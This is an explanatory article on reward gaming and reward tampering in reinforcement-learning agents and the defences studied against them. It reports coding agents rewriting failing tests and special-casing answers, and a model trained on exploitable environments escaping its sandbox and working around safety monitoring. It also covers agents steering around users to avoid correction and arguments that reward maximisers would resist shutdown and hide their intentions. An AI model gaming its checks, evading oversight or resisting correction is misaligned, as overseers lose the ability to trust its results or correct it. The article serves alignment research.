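# Human-fixed reward specifications for autonomous agents and defences against reward gaming

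## What a reward specification is and how agents game it

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, and a scoring rule turns the result into a number called the reward. A training algorithm then adjusts the agent to make behaviour that leads to high rewards more likely. Nobody has to show the agent how to do the task. For years, the method's best-known uses were games and simulated robots. Developers of large language models have since adopted it for complex work such as software development, as NIST, the US standards institute, notes in its account of AI models that cheat on evaluations.

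The training algorithm uses only the score, not what the designers intended when they wrote the scoring rule. If a behaviour scores well without doing the task, training still strengthens it.

### Actions, policies and total reward

The usual formal model is the Markov decision process, which Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, take as their starting point. Time runs in steps. At step t the environment is in a state Sₜ and the agent takes an action Aₜ. The next state then follows with a probability T(Sₜ₊₁ | Sₜ, Aₜ), which depends only on the current state and action. Each state yields a reward Rₜ. The agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses its next action, and the agent's objective is the expected value of the sum

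R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₘ

over the m states of one attempt. Their running example is a small grid where the agent can push rocks and diamonds about. At every step the reward is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there. A diamond that arrives early goes on earning at each later step, so the best policy fetches diamonds quickly and leaves the rocks outside.

For a coding agent, the policy is a language model, the state is the contents of the project's files plus the session history, and an action is a command or an edit. A trajectory is the full record of one attempt, including observations, actions and the final state. The reward specification is the written rule or program that turns a trajectory, or only its final state, into a number. The grader is the component that applies it, and may be a test suite, a rule engine or another model acting as judge. Designers often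 give a single outcome reward at the end, such as 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. They can also give step rewards for individual actions.

In group-relative training, a common method for language-model agents, the agent attempts the same task several times, the grader scores every attempt, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average from each score. Attempts above the average become more likely and those below it less likely, in proportion to their distance from it (some versions also divide by the spread of the group's scores). If passes score 1 and failures 0, and two of eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so each pass counts +0.75 and each failure −0.25. If all eight score the same, every difference is zero and the agent learns nothing from the group. On a task that is too hard for it, the agent might fail honestly in seven attempts and, in the eighth, rewrite the failing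 test so that it passes. The average is then 0.125 and the rewriting attempt counts +0.875, so it affects the update more than any other attempt in the group.

### The designer's goal and the measured proxy

Everitt and colleagues distinguish the intended reward, which would encourage the task the designer wants done, from the observed reward, which the agent actually receives. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a gap between the two in an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people take the aim of the game to be finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing. Instead, the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and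 repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing each pass to their return. Its score was on average 20 percent higher than that of human players, even though it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track.

In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) attribute the failure to the points for targets, a step reward meant to help the agent reach the finish. The circling was also an early case of padding, where an agent adds easy actions that raise the reward but don't advance the task.

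Agents can also game a reward that depends only on the end result. In another case from the same collection, a robot arm was supposed to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one, and its reward measured the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead. A fuller rule would also have required the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. These conditions are easy to leave out until someone has seen the flipped block.

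Krakovna and colleagues add that better training algorithms make such errors more serious, because a weak agent may never find a loophole that a strong one finds. They also acknowledge that no objective test separates an exploit from a welcome surprise. The Go program AlphaGo's Move 37 was also unexpected, and its designers were delighted with it. Whether a trajectory counts as gaming therefore depends on what the designer wanted, and the grader contains only the part of this that someone managed to write down.

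### Gaming, tampering and the coding agent

Reward gaming, which much of the literature calls "reward hacking", means gaining reward in a way the designer did not intend and would not accept. As the Brazilian business magazine Exame (2026) explains, the term describes the result of a badly specified task or a leaky evaluation, not a human-like intention to cheat.

Reward tampering is a kind of gaming in which the agent changes the grader, the grader's inputs or the process that sets the reward. The boat did not tamper, because the game counted its points correctly. Everitt and colleagues use the terms differently, reserving "gaming" for cases like the boat's and treating tampering as separate. They describe two types of tampering. In the first, the agent influences the reward function itself, for instance by editing its source code or distorting the feedback that trains it. In the second,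 the agent influences the information the function receives about the world. A simulated robot hand in Krakovna and colleagues' collection came close to the second type. It hovered between the camera and the object, which fooled the human evaluator, whose feedback trained the reward, into seeing a successful grasp.

When an agent is asked to fix a bug and a test suite checks the fix, it can repair the program, or it can alter the tests until they pass and leave the bug in place. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often agents take such shortcuts. It uses tasks from two established coding benchmarks, with the tests altered to contradict the written task. For example, one task asks for a function that recognises prime numbers, but the altered test passes only if the function classifies 7 as not prime. Agents were told to follow the written task and leave the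 tests alone, so any pass meant that an agent had violated those instructions.

OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the impossible tasks in one version built from multi-file software projects, and 2.9% in the matching version built from short algorithmic problems. On the software-project tasks, more capable models generally cheated more, which fits the prediction about strong agents and loopholes, although newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. On a set of algorithmic problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated more than 85% of the time under a loose prompt and 1% of the time under one that told it to stop and report flawed tests. These runs tested finished models and gave no reward, so they show that the models tend to cheat but not which part of training produced that tendency.

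The agents used some methods that count as tampering and others that game the tests without tampering. Editing the test file is tampering. Writing a program that checks for the input 7 and returns the expected answer is gaming without tampering, and so is writing one that counts how often the test has called it and changes its answer accordingly. Some agents returned an object whose equality check always came out true. This is a borderline case, because the test file is unchanged but its comparison always passes. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) makes a similar distinction in its catalogue of gaming on software tasks, listing alteration of the evaluation harness separately from code fitted to the visible tests. It also lists a third method, in which the agent searches the web for the exact wording of the bug report and finds the published fix.

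The 2025 rates are out of date, and later measurements vary widely. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. As of December 2026, that share was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 18.6% for Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen. From the same tests, Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. On CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Claude Opus 5.5 ranks as the most honest model with an 11% probability of cheating, and the next best has 39%, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. A cheating rate depends on the tasks as well as the model, so comparisons across benchmarks mean little.

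### Fixed, out of reach, written by hand

People who call a reward "fixed" may mean that it stays the same throughout training, that the agent cannot influence it, or that a person wrote it and no data shaped it. A reward can have any one of these properties without the others.

Take a learned reward model, a grader that developers fit to data such as human preferences between pairs of answers. If they finish fitting it, freeze it and only then train the agent, the reward is fixed for the whole run although nobody wrote it by hand. It may sit on a machine the agent cannot reach. (Such models have failures of their own when an agent trains hard against them.)

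By contrast, an agent can edit a test suite in its working folder, even if a programmer wrote every line and has no plans to change it. Zhong and colleagues ran their software-project tasks with the tests writable, read-only and hidden, which changed how much the agent could influence the tests but not who wrote them. Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to close to zero, but the agents then did worse on the original tasks, which could be solved honestly. Making the tests read-only restored performance on those tasks and stopped the agents from editing tests, but they still special-cased answers and rigged comparisons.

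A reward can also change during training even when the agent has no access to it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a case from the training of Claude Mythos Preview. In February 2026 the company noticed that the model was gaming a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers and caveats to its answers. It discarded three days of training, returned to an earlier copy of the model and changed the training environments before continuing. The model's behaviour prompted the revision, so in a loose sense the model influenced its later training. Designers assume that the reward they implemented will come to match the one they intended under certain conditions, and Everitt and colleagues define tampering as making those conditions fail. One of those conditions is that people can correct the training after watching the agent, so prompting a correction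 is not tampering, although blocking one would be.

The reward in the boat race was fixed in all three senses: people wrote the scoring rule, it never changed, and the agent could not edit it. The agent still gamed it. Keeping a reward fixed and out of the agent's reach defends against tampering but does not correct errors in the rule. Outside a simulator, the reward is not automatically out of reach either. Krakovna and colleagues point out that every specification exists physically, as a program on a computer or as preferences in somebody's head, and an agent acting in the real world may be able to affect either.

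### What else an agent learns when it learns to game

An experiment described in Anthropic's post of 31 August 2026 suggests that gaming does more damage than just producing useless high scores. The company trained an Opus-class model on 80 reinforcement-learning environments, each made up of a task, its surroundings and a grader. These were real environments, and nobody had planted the loopholes. An environment qualified if monitoring had caught a model gaming it during at least one real training run, or if a quality review had found that a model could game it.

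Anthropic then tested the resulting model in simulated scenarios, some of which drew on security incidents of that summer involving its own models and OpenAI's. A second language model made up the result of every tool call, so no real system was at risk. The trained model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox, the sealed-off area it was meant to work in, and to attack simulated systems belonging to the company and to outsiders. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward function, to give dangerous advice when a grader would reward it, and to work around safety monitoring in order to cheat. Anthropic ran the same security simulations on the version of the model from before this training and on several of its public models, and none misbehaved to the same degree.

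The comparison with the model's earlier self is the most useful part of the design, because it ties the change to the added training. It does not fully isolate the effect of the loopholes. A fuller test would also train a copy of the earlier model for as long on 80 sound environments, but the post mentions no such control. The public models, whose training was far better vetted, partly fill this gap. The post also gives no rates of misbehaviour, so the size of the effect remains unclear. Training only on exploitable environments is an extreme case, and Anthropic says that cheating in training is not the only cause of alignment problems or of the incidents that summer.

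Milder signs of the same spread had already appeared in ordinary training. During the February episode, Mythos Preview was also writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks that had never mentioned a reviewer. Anthropic attributed this to other environments whose prompts did mention one. Loopholes are not rare in practice. In April 2026 the company froze changes to its production environments for about a month to overhaul them, and flagged more than 10% of those in use for faults including reward gaming, broken tasks and misconfiguration. It also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from the automated monitors as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in training for longer.

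## Why an agent should not influence its own reward function

Most of the loopholes described so far were in reward functions that designers finished writing before the agent started. Designers often can't write a good reward function in advance, so they let the system learn one from people's answers, corrections or choices between two attempts. People can then repair the reward function when the agent finds an exploit. But if the agent is maximising its reward function while still learning what that function is, it can raise its score by steering the learning towards a function that is easy to satisfy.

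Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) worked out when an agent can influence its own reward function in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*. In one example, an algorithm asks a user for a secret password and indirectly earns reward when the user enters it correctly. The algorithm does best by telling the user the password. The user's answer was supposed to give the algorithm information, but maximising the reward makes information flow from the algorithm to the user instead.

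### How an agent can choose its own reward

In their model, one attempt produces a history h = a₁o₁a₂o₂…aₙoₙ, in which the agent's actions alternate with the observations that follow them. A reward function R assigns a number to each complete history. A reward-learning process, written ρ, assigns a probability to each candidate reward function, given a complete history:

P(R | h, ρ)

The agent chooses the policy π that maximises the expected value of

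Σ P(R | h, ρ) · R(h), summed over the candidates R.

This is the average of the candidates' scores, weighted by each candidate's probability. The history appears twice in this average because it both records the behaviour to be scored and determines which reward function scores it.

The running example is a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer. "Banker" selects the reward function R_B, which gives a reward of 10, and "doctor" selects R_D, which gives 1, on the assumption that success comes more easily in banking. The child's only decision is whether to ask the mother or the father. There are four possible environments, BB, BD, DB and DD, where the first letter is the mother's answer and the second is the father's. The child's prior, ξ, gives the probability of each.

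Suppose first that the child knows the environment is BD. Asking the mother is then certain to lead to R_B, and asking the father to R_D, so the child learns nothing from the answer. Although it appears to consult a parent, it is choosing its own reward function, and it gets 10 or 1 depending on whom it asks.

To say exactly what has gone wrong, Armstrong and colleagues average the reward functions themselves. Write E(h) for the average of the candidates after history h, weighted by P(R | h, ρ). The learning process is unriggable if

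Σ P(h | π, ξ) · E(h), summed over histories h,

is the same for every policy π, and stays independent of the policy from any point partway through an attempt. Otherwise it is riggable. An agent with an unriggable process can still earn more by acting well, but it can't shift the average function that scores its actions. In the BD case the sum is R_B if the child asks the mother and R_D if it asks the father, so the process is riggable.

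If all four environments instead have probability 1/4, each parent answers "banker" half the time, so the expected reward function is ½R_B + ½R_D whichever parent the child asks. With these payoffs, that function has a value of 5.5. The process is now unriggable, but the parents still disagree in half the environments, where the child's choice of parent determines the career.

A stricter condition rules this out. A process is uninfluenceable if the right reward function depends only on the environment, and the history merely provides evidence about which environment the agent is in. Formally, there must be a rule η that assigns probabilities to reward functions in each environment μ, such that

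P(R | h, ρ) = Σ P(R | η, μ) · P(μ | h, ξ), summed over environments μ.

The last factor is the agent's updated belief about the environment after seeing h. No such rule exists when all four environments are equally likely. After the mother says "banker", BB and BD remain equally likely, and the process gives R_B probability 1. An average of two probabilities equals 1 only if both are 1, so η would have to give R_B probability 1 in BD. After the father says "doctor", the same reasoning about BD and DD means η would also have to give R_D probability 1 in BD, which is impossible because R_B already has probability 1 there.

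The third prior gives BB and DD a probability of 1/2 each, so the parents always agree. The expected reward function is again ½R_B + ½R_D, with a value of 5.5, but this time a suitable η exists, which assigns R_B to BB and R_D to DD. The child learns which world it is in by asking either parent, as learning a reward function was meant to work.

### Manipulation that leaves the average unchanged

A second example, about chess, shows why it isn't enough for a process to be unriggable. A coin flip decides which side the agent plays. On heads, it plays white and its reward is 1 if white wins. On tails, it plays black and its reward is 1 if white does not win. Before the flip, the agent may swap the two reward functions but not the sides. Each function has probability 1/2 with or without the swap, so the process is unriggable. But the agent still gains by swapping, because it is then rewarded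 for failing to win, and losing a game on purpose is much easier than winning one.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. For any unriggable process, they construct an uninfluenceable one, possibly over a larger set of environments, that gives the same predictions about observations and the same expected reward function after every history. In the example of the child, where the four environments are equally likely, the construction assigns (3/2)R_B − (1/2)R_D to BB, (3/2)R_D − (1/2)R_B to DD, and an equal mixture of R_B and R_D to the two environments where the parents disagree. If the mother says "banker", averaging over BB and BD gives R_B, as before.

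The theorem doesn't fix the chess agent's behaviour, because an uninfluenceable reward can still be a bad one. Two processes with the same expected reward functions have the same optimal policies, so swapping and losing is still optimal under the uninfluenceable counterpart of the chess process.

A worse defect of riggable processes is that the optimal policy can score lower than an alternative under every candidate reward function. Suppose the child who knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" also incurs a penalty of 1 for asking the mother, whichever reward function applies. Asking her yields 10 − 1 = 9 and asking the father yields 1, so the optimal policy is to ask the mother. But under R_B alone, asking the father would have scored 10 against 9, and under R_D alone 1 against 0. The agent accepts this certain loss because asking the mother makes R_B its reward function,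 and it can score higher on R_B than on R_D.

An unriggable process never leads the optimal policy to take a sure loss. A riggable process doesn't always do so either. Without the penalty, for example, the child loses nothing by asking the mother. But Armstrong and colleagues prove that for every riggable process, the candidate reward functions can be replaced with others, in a way that preserves weighted averages, so that the optimal policy takes a sure loss. A designer who doesn't see this behaviour with one set of payoffs therefore can't assume that it won't appear when the payoffs change.

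### Learning from what people would have said

Armstrong and colleagues offer a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable, which they illustrate with a reward written in an envelope. An agent told to maximise the reward that somebody wrote an hour ago has nothing to manipulate, but an agent told to maximise whatever the envelope will contain an hour from now can write its own reward. Their remedy is to use the reward that the envelope would have contained if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent could still put a note in the envelope, but it would learn nothing from the note about that hypothetical reward.

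More generally, the designer picks a default policy π₀ and defines the right reward in each environment as the one that π₀ would have led to:

P(R | η, μ) = Σ P(h | π₀, μ) · P(R | h, ρ), summed over histories h.

The agent's actual policy doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so its actions can't change the answer.

An experiment tested this in a small grid. From the agent's starting point, the father is one square west and the mother is two squares east. A pile of money, worth 10 under R_B, is one square north, and a stethoscope, worth 1 under R_D, is one square south. Each turn subtracts 0.1 from the reward. Until it asks a parent, an agent treats the two reward functions as equally likely. The default policy walks east to the mother, so for the counterfactual agent the right reward is the one she would name. Both agents learned by Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run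 reward of each action in each state, and each agent's training was repeated 1,000 times.

| What the parents would answer | Standard agent, by its own measure | Standard agent, by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Both "banker" or both "doctor", equally likely | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

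In the first row, the standard agent walks to the mother even though it can already predict her answer, because only her answer makes R_B certain. The counterfactual agent goes straight to the money. In the second row, the standard agent avoids both parents. Until it asks, the money counts for half of 10, but asking either parent would make it worth nothing. In the third row, the standard agent asks the father because he is closer, then follows his advice even where the mother would have disagreed.

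The third result depends on the choice to treat the mother's answer as correct. If the default policy had been to walk to the father, the standard agent's choice would have been right. The second row is better evidence, because both parents say "doctor" there and the agent takes the money anyway.

The remedy is also hard to implement. The designer has to choose a harmless default policy, and the agent has to estimate what would have happened under it. Armstrong and colleagues add that "asking" and "parent" would need definitions a machine can apply, and they leave that problem open.

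### Scoring future plans by the present reward function

Everitt, Hutter and their co-authors start from an existing reward function that the agent can alter. In their grid of rocks and diamonds, special tiles hold two numbers, the reward for each rock and the reward for each diamond in the goal area. Stepping on a tile flips its number between −1 and +1. The user wants diamonds, but the function initially rewards rocks. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the function. An ordinary reward-maximising agent gets the most reward by setting both numbers to +1 and collecting all the rocks and diamonds.

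It does so because its objective scores each future state by whatever function will be in force at that moment. Write Θₜ for the reward function's settings at step t. At step k the ordinary agent maximises

R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ₊₁) + R(Sₖ₊₂; Θₖ₊₂) + … + R(Sₘ; Θₘ).

The proposed change, which the authors trace to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 2007, is to score every future state with the function in force now:

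R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ) + R(Sₖ₊₂; Θₖ) + … + R(Sₘ; Θₖ).

This is called current-RF optimisation, where RF stands for reward function. The agent can still alter later reward functions, but doing so no longer adds to its plan's score. It can't alter Θₖ, which was set before the action at step k. For a coding agent, the equivalent is to judge the plan "rewrite the failing test, then run the tests" by the tests as they stand before the rewrite. The plan scores badly because the bug is still there.

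The agent needs query access, which is the ability to find out what reward the current reward function would give in a situation that hasn't happened yet. This is easy when a program determines the reward and much harder when a human judge does.

In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter describe an experiment in a similar grid, where the rules are words on the floor that the agent can push around. The reward function correctly rewards diamonds at first, but there are more rocks than diamonds. A standard agent soon learned to change the rule and gather rocks instead. It collected more reward than the current-RF agent but did much worse at collecting diamonds, so choosing between them by their reward curves alone would have meant picking the wrong agent.

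The authors would rather change the agent's objective than restrict its access to the reward function. They don't expect isolation or encryption to work indefinitely, because a capable enough agent may find a way round most defences.

### Why such an agent may resist correction

Under current-RF optimisation, the agent's objective changes whenever its reward function does. If the function rewards rocks today and diamonds tomorrow, the agent may push rocks into the goal area today and clear them out tomorrow. Everitt and colleagues describe two ways of handling this, which have opposite effects on human oversight.

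One kind of agent takes future changes to its reward function into account when it plans. It judges those futures by its current function, so it has reason to keep that function unchanged. This protects the function from correction as much as from tampering. In the grid where the function wrongly rewards rocks, the agent walks around the user to avoid a correction that would make it collect diamonds, and goes on gathering rocks.

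The other kind plans as if today's function will govern all its future actions, even though it won't. Such an agent gains nothing from protecting or changing the function. In the same grid, it neither avoids the user nor touches the reward tiles, so it receives the correction and gathers diamonds as intended. The paper suggests that the training algorithm may determine which kind of agent a designer gets. Q-learning may tend to produce agents that ignore the coming change, while some variants of SARSA, a related method that learns from the actions the agent actually takes next, may tend to produce agents that plan for it.

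An agent that ignores future changes to its reward function is the better choice where people expect to correct the function, while one that plans for those changes is better where the main danger is accidental damage to it. The guarantees for both designs rest on assumptions that may fail. One is that the reward function stays private and affects the world only through the agent's actions. If others can inspect the function, the agent might gain by changing it to convince them that the agent will cooperate.

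An ordinary reward maximiser has a different reason to resist. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that if an agent maximises the sum of its future rewards and could overwrite them, its optimal policy includes preventing anyone from switching it off or undoing the change, and hiding its intentions until it could succeed. The argument concerns systems much more capable than those in any experiment described here, and it assumes that training produces an agent that plans to maximise reward over an indefinite future.

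Everitt and colleagues also consider agents that treat corrections as evidence about what the user intended. These agents can prepare for corrections and ignore any they judge uninformative. If the designer's model of how people give feedback is wrong, the agent may dismiss a correction it needed. The theory also doesn't prevent an agent from gathering evidence by bad means, such as interrogating the user. Everitt and colleagues suggest an agent that learns in this way but ignores possible changes to the learning process itself, so that people can switch the learning off if it goes wrong.

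### A test in trained agents

For years, current-RF optimisation was mostly theoretical. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) turned it into a way to filter the experiences an agent learns from. When a new experience's reward differs from what the agent expected, the method simulates a short period of further training with the experience and another without it. It scores the resulting policies using the agent's current estimate of long-run reward and discards the experience if including it lowers the score.

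In one version of the rocks and diamonds task, a switch changes the reward for a rock from −1 to +10. An ordinary learner finds the switch and exploits it. The filtered agent rejects the experiences that would teach it to push rocks, because diamonds are still worth more under its current estimate. Across four grids and three simulated robot tasks, with ten runs of each, the filtered agents performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward.

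The agent had considerable help in achieving these results. It must begin with experience that contains no gaming, since otherwise its estimate can't be used to distinguish progress from exploitation. For the grids, this experience came from versions with the loophole removed, but a designer can only remove a known loophole. Random behaviour was enough for the robot tasks, where the loophole was hard to hit by chance. Most of the experiments also scored the two policies with the environment's true dynamics, which agents outside a simulator don't have. If the estimate is always within ε of the true return, the filter provably rejects any experience that would lower true performance by more than 2ε, but there is no guarantee that ε is small.

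### Tampering with what the grader sees

Protecting the reward function doesn't help if the agent feeds it false information. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a grid where the agent and its reward function receive only a view of four nearby squares. On certain tiles the agent can add a fake diamond to this view, as if it had taped a picture to its camera lens. It earns the most reward by filling the view with fakes and then walking to the goal area. Current-RF optimisation doesn't remove this incentive, because the current reward function also gives a high score to a view full of diamonds.

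One remedy is to let the reward depend on the whole history of actions and observations. If some fixed policy reliably does the task, a reward function can stop giving reward once the agent deviates from that policy. However, anyone able to write such a function could usually program the policy directly.

The more promising remedy, which comes from Bill Hibbard's 2012 work, is to compute the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its raw observations. An agent that has covered its lens with pictures of diamonds may later have to predict what it will see once they are gone. Keeping track of the real diamonds in its internal model would help it make that prediction, and a reward based on that model would not count the pictures.

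The grader then has to read those beliefs correctly. Suppose the numbers (0.9, 0.1) in the agent's model mean 90% confidence that the task is done. After further training, the same confidence might appear as (0.1, 0.9), and a grader that still uses the old encoding would reward the opposite behaviour. Reading beliefs reliably from a large language model's internal states would be difficult.

An agent that shares its observations with the grader has a reason not to fake them, because it would lose accurate information itself. Everitt and colleagues note that this deterrent disappears when the agent and grader see different things. Coding agents are often in that position, because they can read the real files while the grader sees only the test results. Opryshko and colleagues also ran into the problem of misleading inputs. In one of their grid environments, the agent is supposed to water tomatoes,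 but a bucket makes every tomato look watered. For this task, they had to give their filter a model of the environment that the bucket didn't distort.

### Language models that set their own reward

Letting an agent report its own grade is a simple way to give it control of its grader's input. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) prove that this can reward manipulation over honest work. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, honest work earns at most r < 1 on average, and some manipulating action always earns 1. An agent that manipulates now can keep doing so and earn 1 on every later step, which is the most it could earn after honest work. Manipulating now therefore earns at least 1 − r more on average, however heavily the agent discounts the future.

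They then trained two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on classifying film reviews, single-digit arithmetic and one-sentence news summaries. In the first condition, an outside check set the reward. In the second, the model also graded itself, but its grade did not affect the reward. In the third, the model's grade was the reward.

On summaries, when Llama's self-grade set its reward, the reward climbed to about 0.95 while measured accuracy stayed around 0.05. With the outside check, reward and accuracy were both about 0.20. The two self-grading conditions used the same prompts, so comparing them isolates the effect of control over the reward. Self-grades on summaries exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 when they set the reward and by about 0.55 when they didn't. More than half of the inflation was therefore ordinary overconfidence, which persisted when the model had no control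 over the reward but did not increase the reward it received. On film reviews, where the right answer is clearer, inflation reached only about 0.20 even when the self-grade set the reward.

The manipulation here consisted of writing a higher number, so the experiment doesn't show how readily a model would find a more complicated route. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews a 2024 experiment by Denison and colleagues that comes closer to testing this. They trained language models on a series of environments that became steadily easier to game, and some models then rewrote their own reward function without being trained to. This happened in under 1% of attempts, and neither retraining on honest behaviour nor training for harmlessness eliminated it. The review warns that such a curriculum may never arise in normal training. Even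 a low rate is some cause for concern, since training amplifies rare behaviour that scores well.

### Which rewards the argument rules out

The danger Armstrong and colleagues describe arises when an agent learns its reward function while maximising it, and its actions affect what it learns. An agent can't influence a learned reward model that developers froze beforehand, so the argument against influence doesn't rule out learning the reward function.

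Armstrong and colleagues expect that any learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, which is a problem for human oversight. A designer who wants an uninfluenceable process has to settle a great deal rigorously in advance, when the least is known about how the agent will behave. They leave open whether some compromise could be almost unriggable and still easy to revise.

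A reward that depends on people's preferences is even harder to protect. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) models people whose preferences change over time, partly because of what the AI system does. It compares eight ways of defining what the system should optimise and finds that all of them may either fail to prevent undesirable influence or make the system impractically cautious. The example of the parents avoids this difficulty because their answers are settled before the child asks.

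Preventing an agent from influencing its reward function also does not fix a bad proxy, as the boat race showed. Everitt and colleagues say that their designs leave open how to specify a good reward function. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) shows that language-model agents gamed proxy rewards in small test grids that researchers first built for simpler agents, and that reinforcement learning did not correct this. The behaviour persisted with larger models of up to 14 billion parameters, different prompts, longer histories and better methods of crediting individual actions.

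## Learned reward models: the case for them and how they fail under optimisation

An agent can't change a learned reward model that developers froze before training, but it can still find answers that the model scores too highly. Such errors are common enough that some developers avoid learned models wherever a program can check the result, but for many tasks nobody knows how to write such a program.

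### The case for learning a reward

Unlike games, tasks such as answering email or running a business have no built-in score. Only the user knows what would count as a good result, and often the user can't spell it out. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed using the user's feedback to learn what counts as a good result. A reward model learns to predict the user's judgements of what the agent does, and the agent trains on the model's scores.

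The proposal assumes that a model can learn people's intentions accurately enough. Most people can work out what others want, and machine learning, given enough labelled examples, has done well with concepts that nobody can define formally, such as the visual difference between cats and dogs. The proposal also assumes that, for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it. This fails for a bare yes-or-no question, since a person who doesn't know the answer can't judge it either, but it usually holds if the user also asks for an explanation, which is easier to check than to write.

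If judging is easier than doing, people can train agents to do things they can't do themselves. Teaching by demonstration requires a person to know which actions to take, and the agent will rarely end up much better than its teacher. If the person judges results instead, reinforcement learning can find the actions that led to them. The reward model also saves labour, because the user judges only a small share of the huge number of attempts that training requires and the model can score the rest.

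Leike and colleagues also argue that if some behaviour would satisfy the user, there is a reward function for which that behaviour is the optimal policy. This doesn't show that feedback would lead a model to that function, and they don't claim that their approach is sure to work. In their design, the reward model and the agent learn at the same time, so the agent can influence the reward model. Freezing the reward model avoids this, but it then gets no feedback on the new behaviour that training produces.

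### A written reward as evidence of what its designer wanted

Another argument for learning rewards is that a designer who writes one by hand has particular situations in mind, and the agent may later meet others. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) therefore treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in the situations she considered, rather than as a definition of what she wanted everywhere.

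In their example, an engineer named Alice builds a robot that should reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She expects only dirt paths and lawns, so her reward doesn't penalise lava. If the robot then meets lava and takes the reward literally, it may drive straight through the lava.

The method describes each trajectory ξ by a list of features φ(ξ), such as the number of squares of each terrain it crosses. A reward is a list of weights w, one for each feature, and a trajectory scores wᵀφ(ξ), the sum of its features multiplied by their weights. Write w̃ for the weights Alice wrote, w\* for the weights she intended, and φ̃ for the average features of the behaviour that w̃ produces on her training map. The method assumes that Alice is more likely to write a reward the better the resulting behaviour serves her real aims on that map:

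P(w̃ | w\*) ∝ exp(β · w\*ᵀφ̃)

The number β expresses how good a reward designer Alice is. Bayes' rule turns this around:

P(w\* | w̃) ∝ P(w\*) · exp(β · w\*ᵀφ̃) / Z(w\*)

Here P(w\*) is the robot's prior belief, and Z(w\*) adds up the same exponential over every reward Alice might have written.

The training map contains no lava, so the count of lava squares in φ̃ is zero, whichever reward Alice writes. Changing the lava weight in w\* from 0 to −100 therefore changes neither the exponential nor Z(w\*), and the robot remains as uncertain about lava as it was at the start. It does learn about grass, because the training map contains grass and Alice's reward steers the robot away from it.

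If the robot maximises its expected reward, it acts on the average of the possible weights, so this uncertainty alone doesn't make it careful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead sample weights from the robot's belief and have it choose the trajectory with the best worst-case score. If the sampled lava weights are +5, 0 and −5, the robot scores each lava square as −5 and takes any detour over dirt with a smaller total penalty.

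They tested this in a grid world where the training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass and the test maps were 5% lava. The cautious robot entered lava in a smaller share of runs than the literal one. It also avoided a form of reward gaming in a second version, where the robot had two sensors that always agreed during training. At test time, lava looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other. The literal robot went to these lava squares when they were close, whereas the cautious one went to the target on which both sensors agreed.

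The method still worked when the robot had no lava detector and Alice's reward was a weighted sum of raw sensor readings. It did much worse when her reward relied on a terrain classifier trained without lava, because the classifier had already labelled each lava square as dirt, grass or target.

The paper acknowledges that a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold, and suggests that the robot use its uncertainty to decide when to ask the designer a question. The method also needs a set of candidate rewards that includes something close to the right one, and the experiments used only simple weighted sums of features. For a language-model agent, there is no obvious list of features to weight.

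### How a reward model learns from preferences

Developers of language models usually skip the written reward and start from comparisons. People see two answers to the same prompt and say which is better. The reward model, typically a language model altered to output a single number r, learns to predict their choices through the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

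Equal scores predict an even split. A 1-point lead for A predicts that people will choose it 73% of the time, and a 3-point lead predicts 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. The predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so a single score can't be interpreted on its own.

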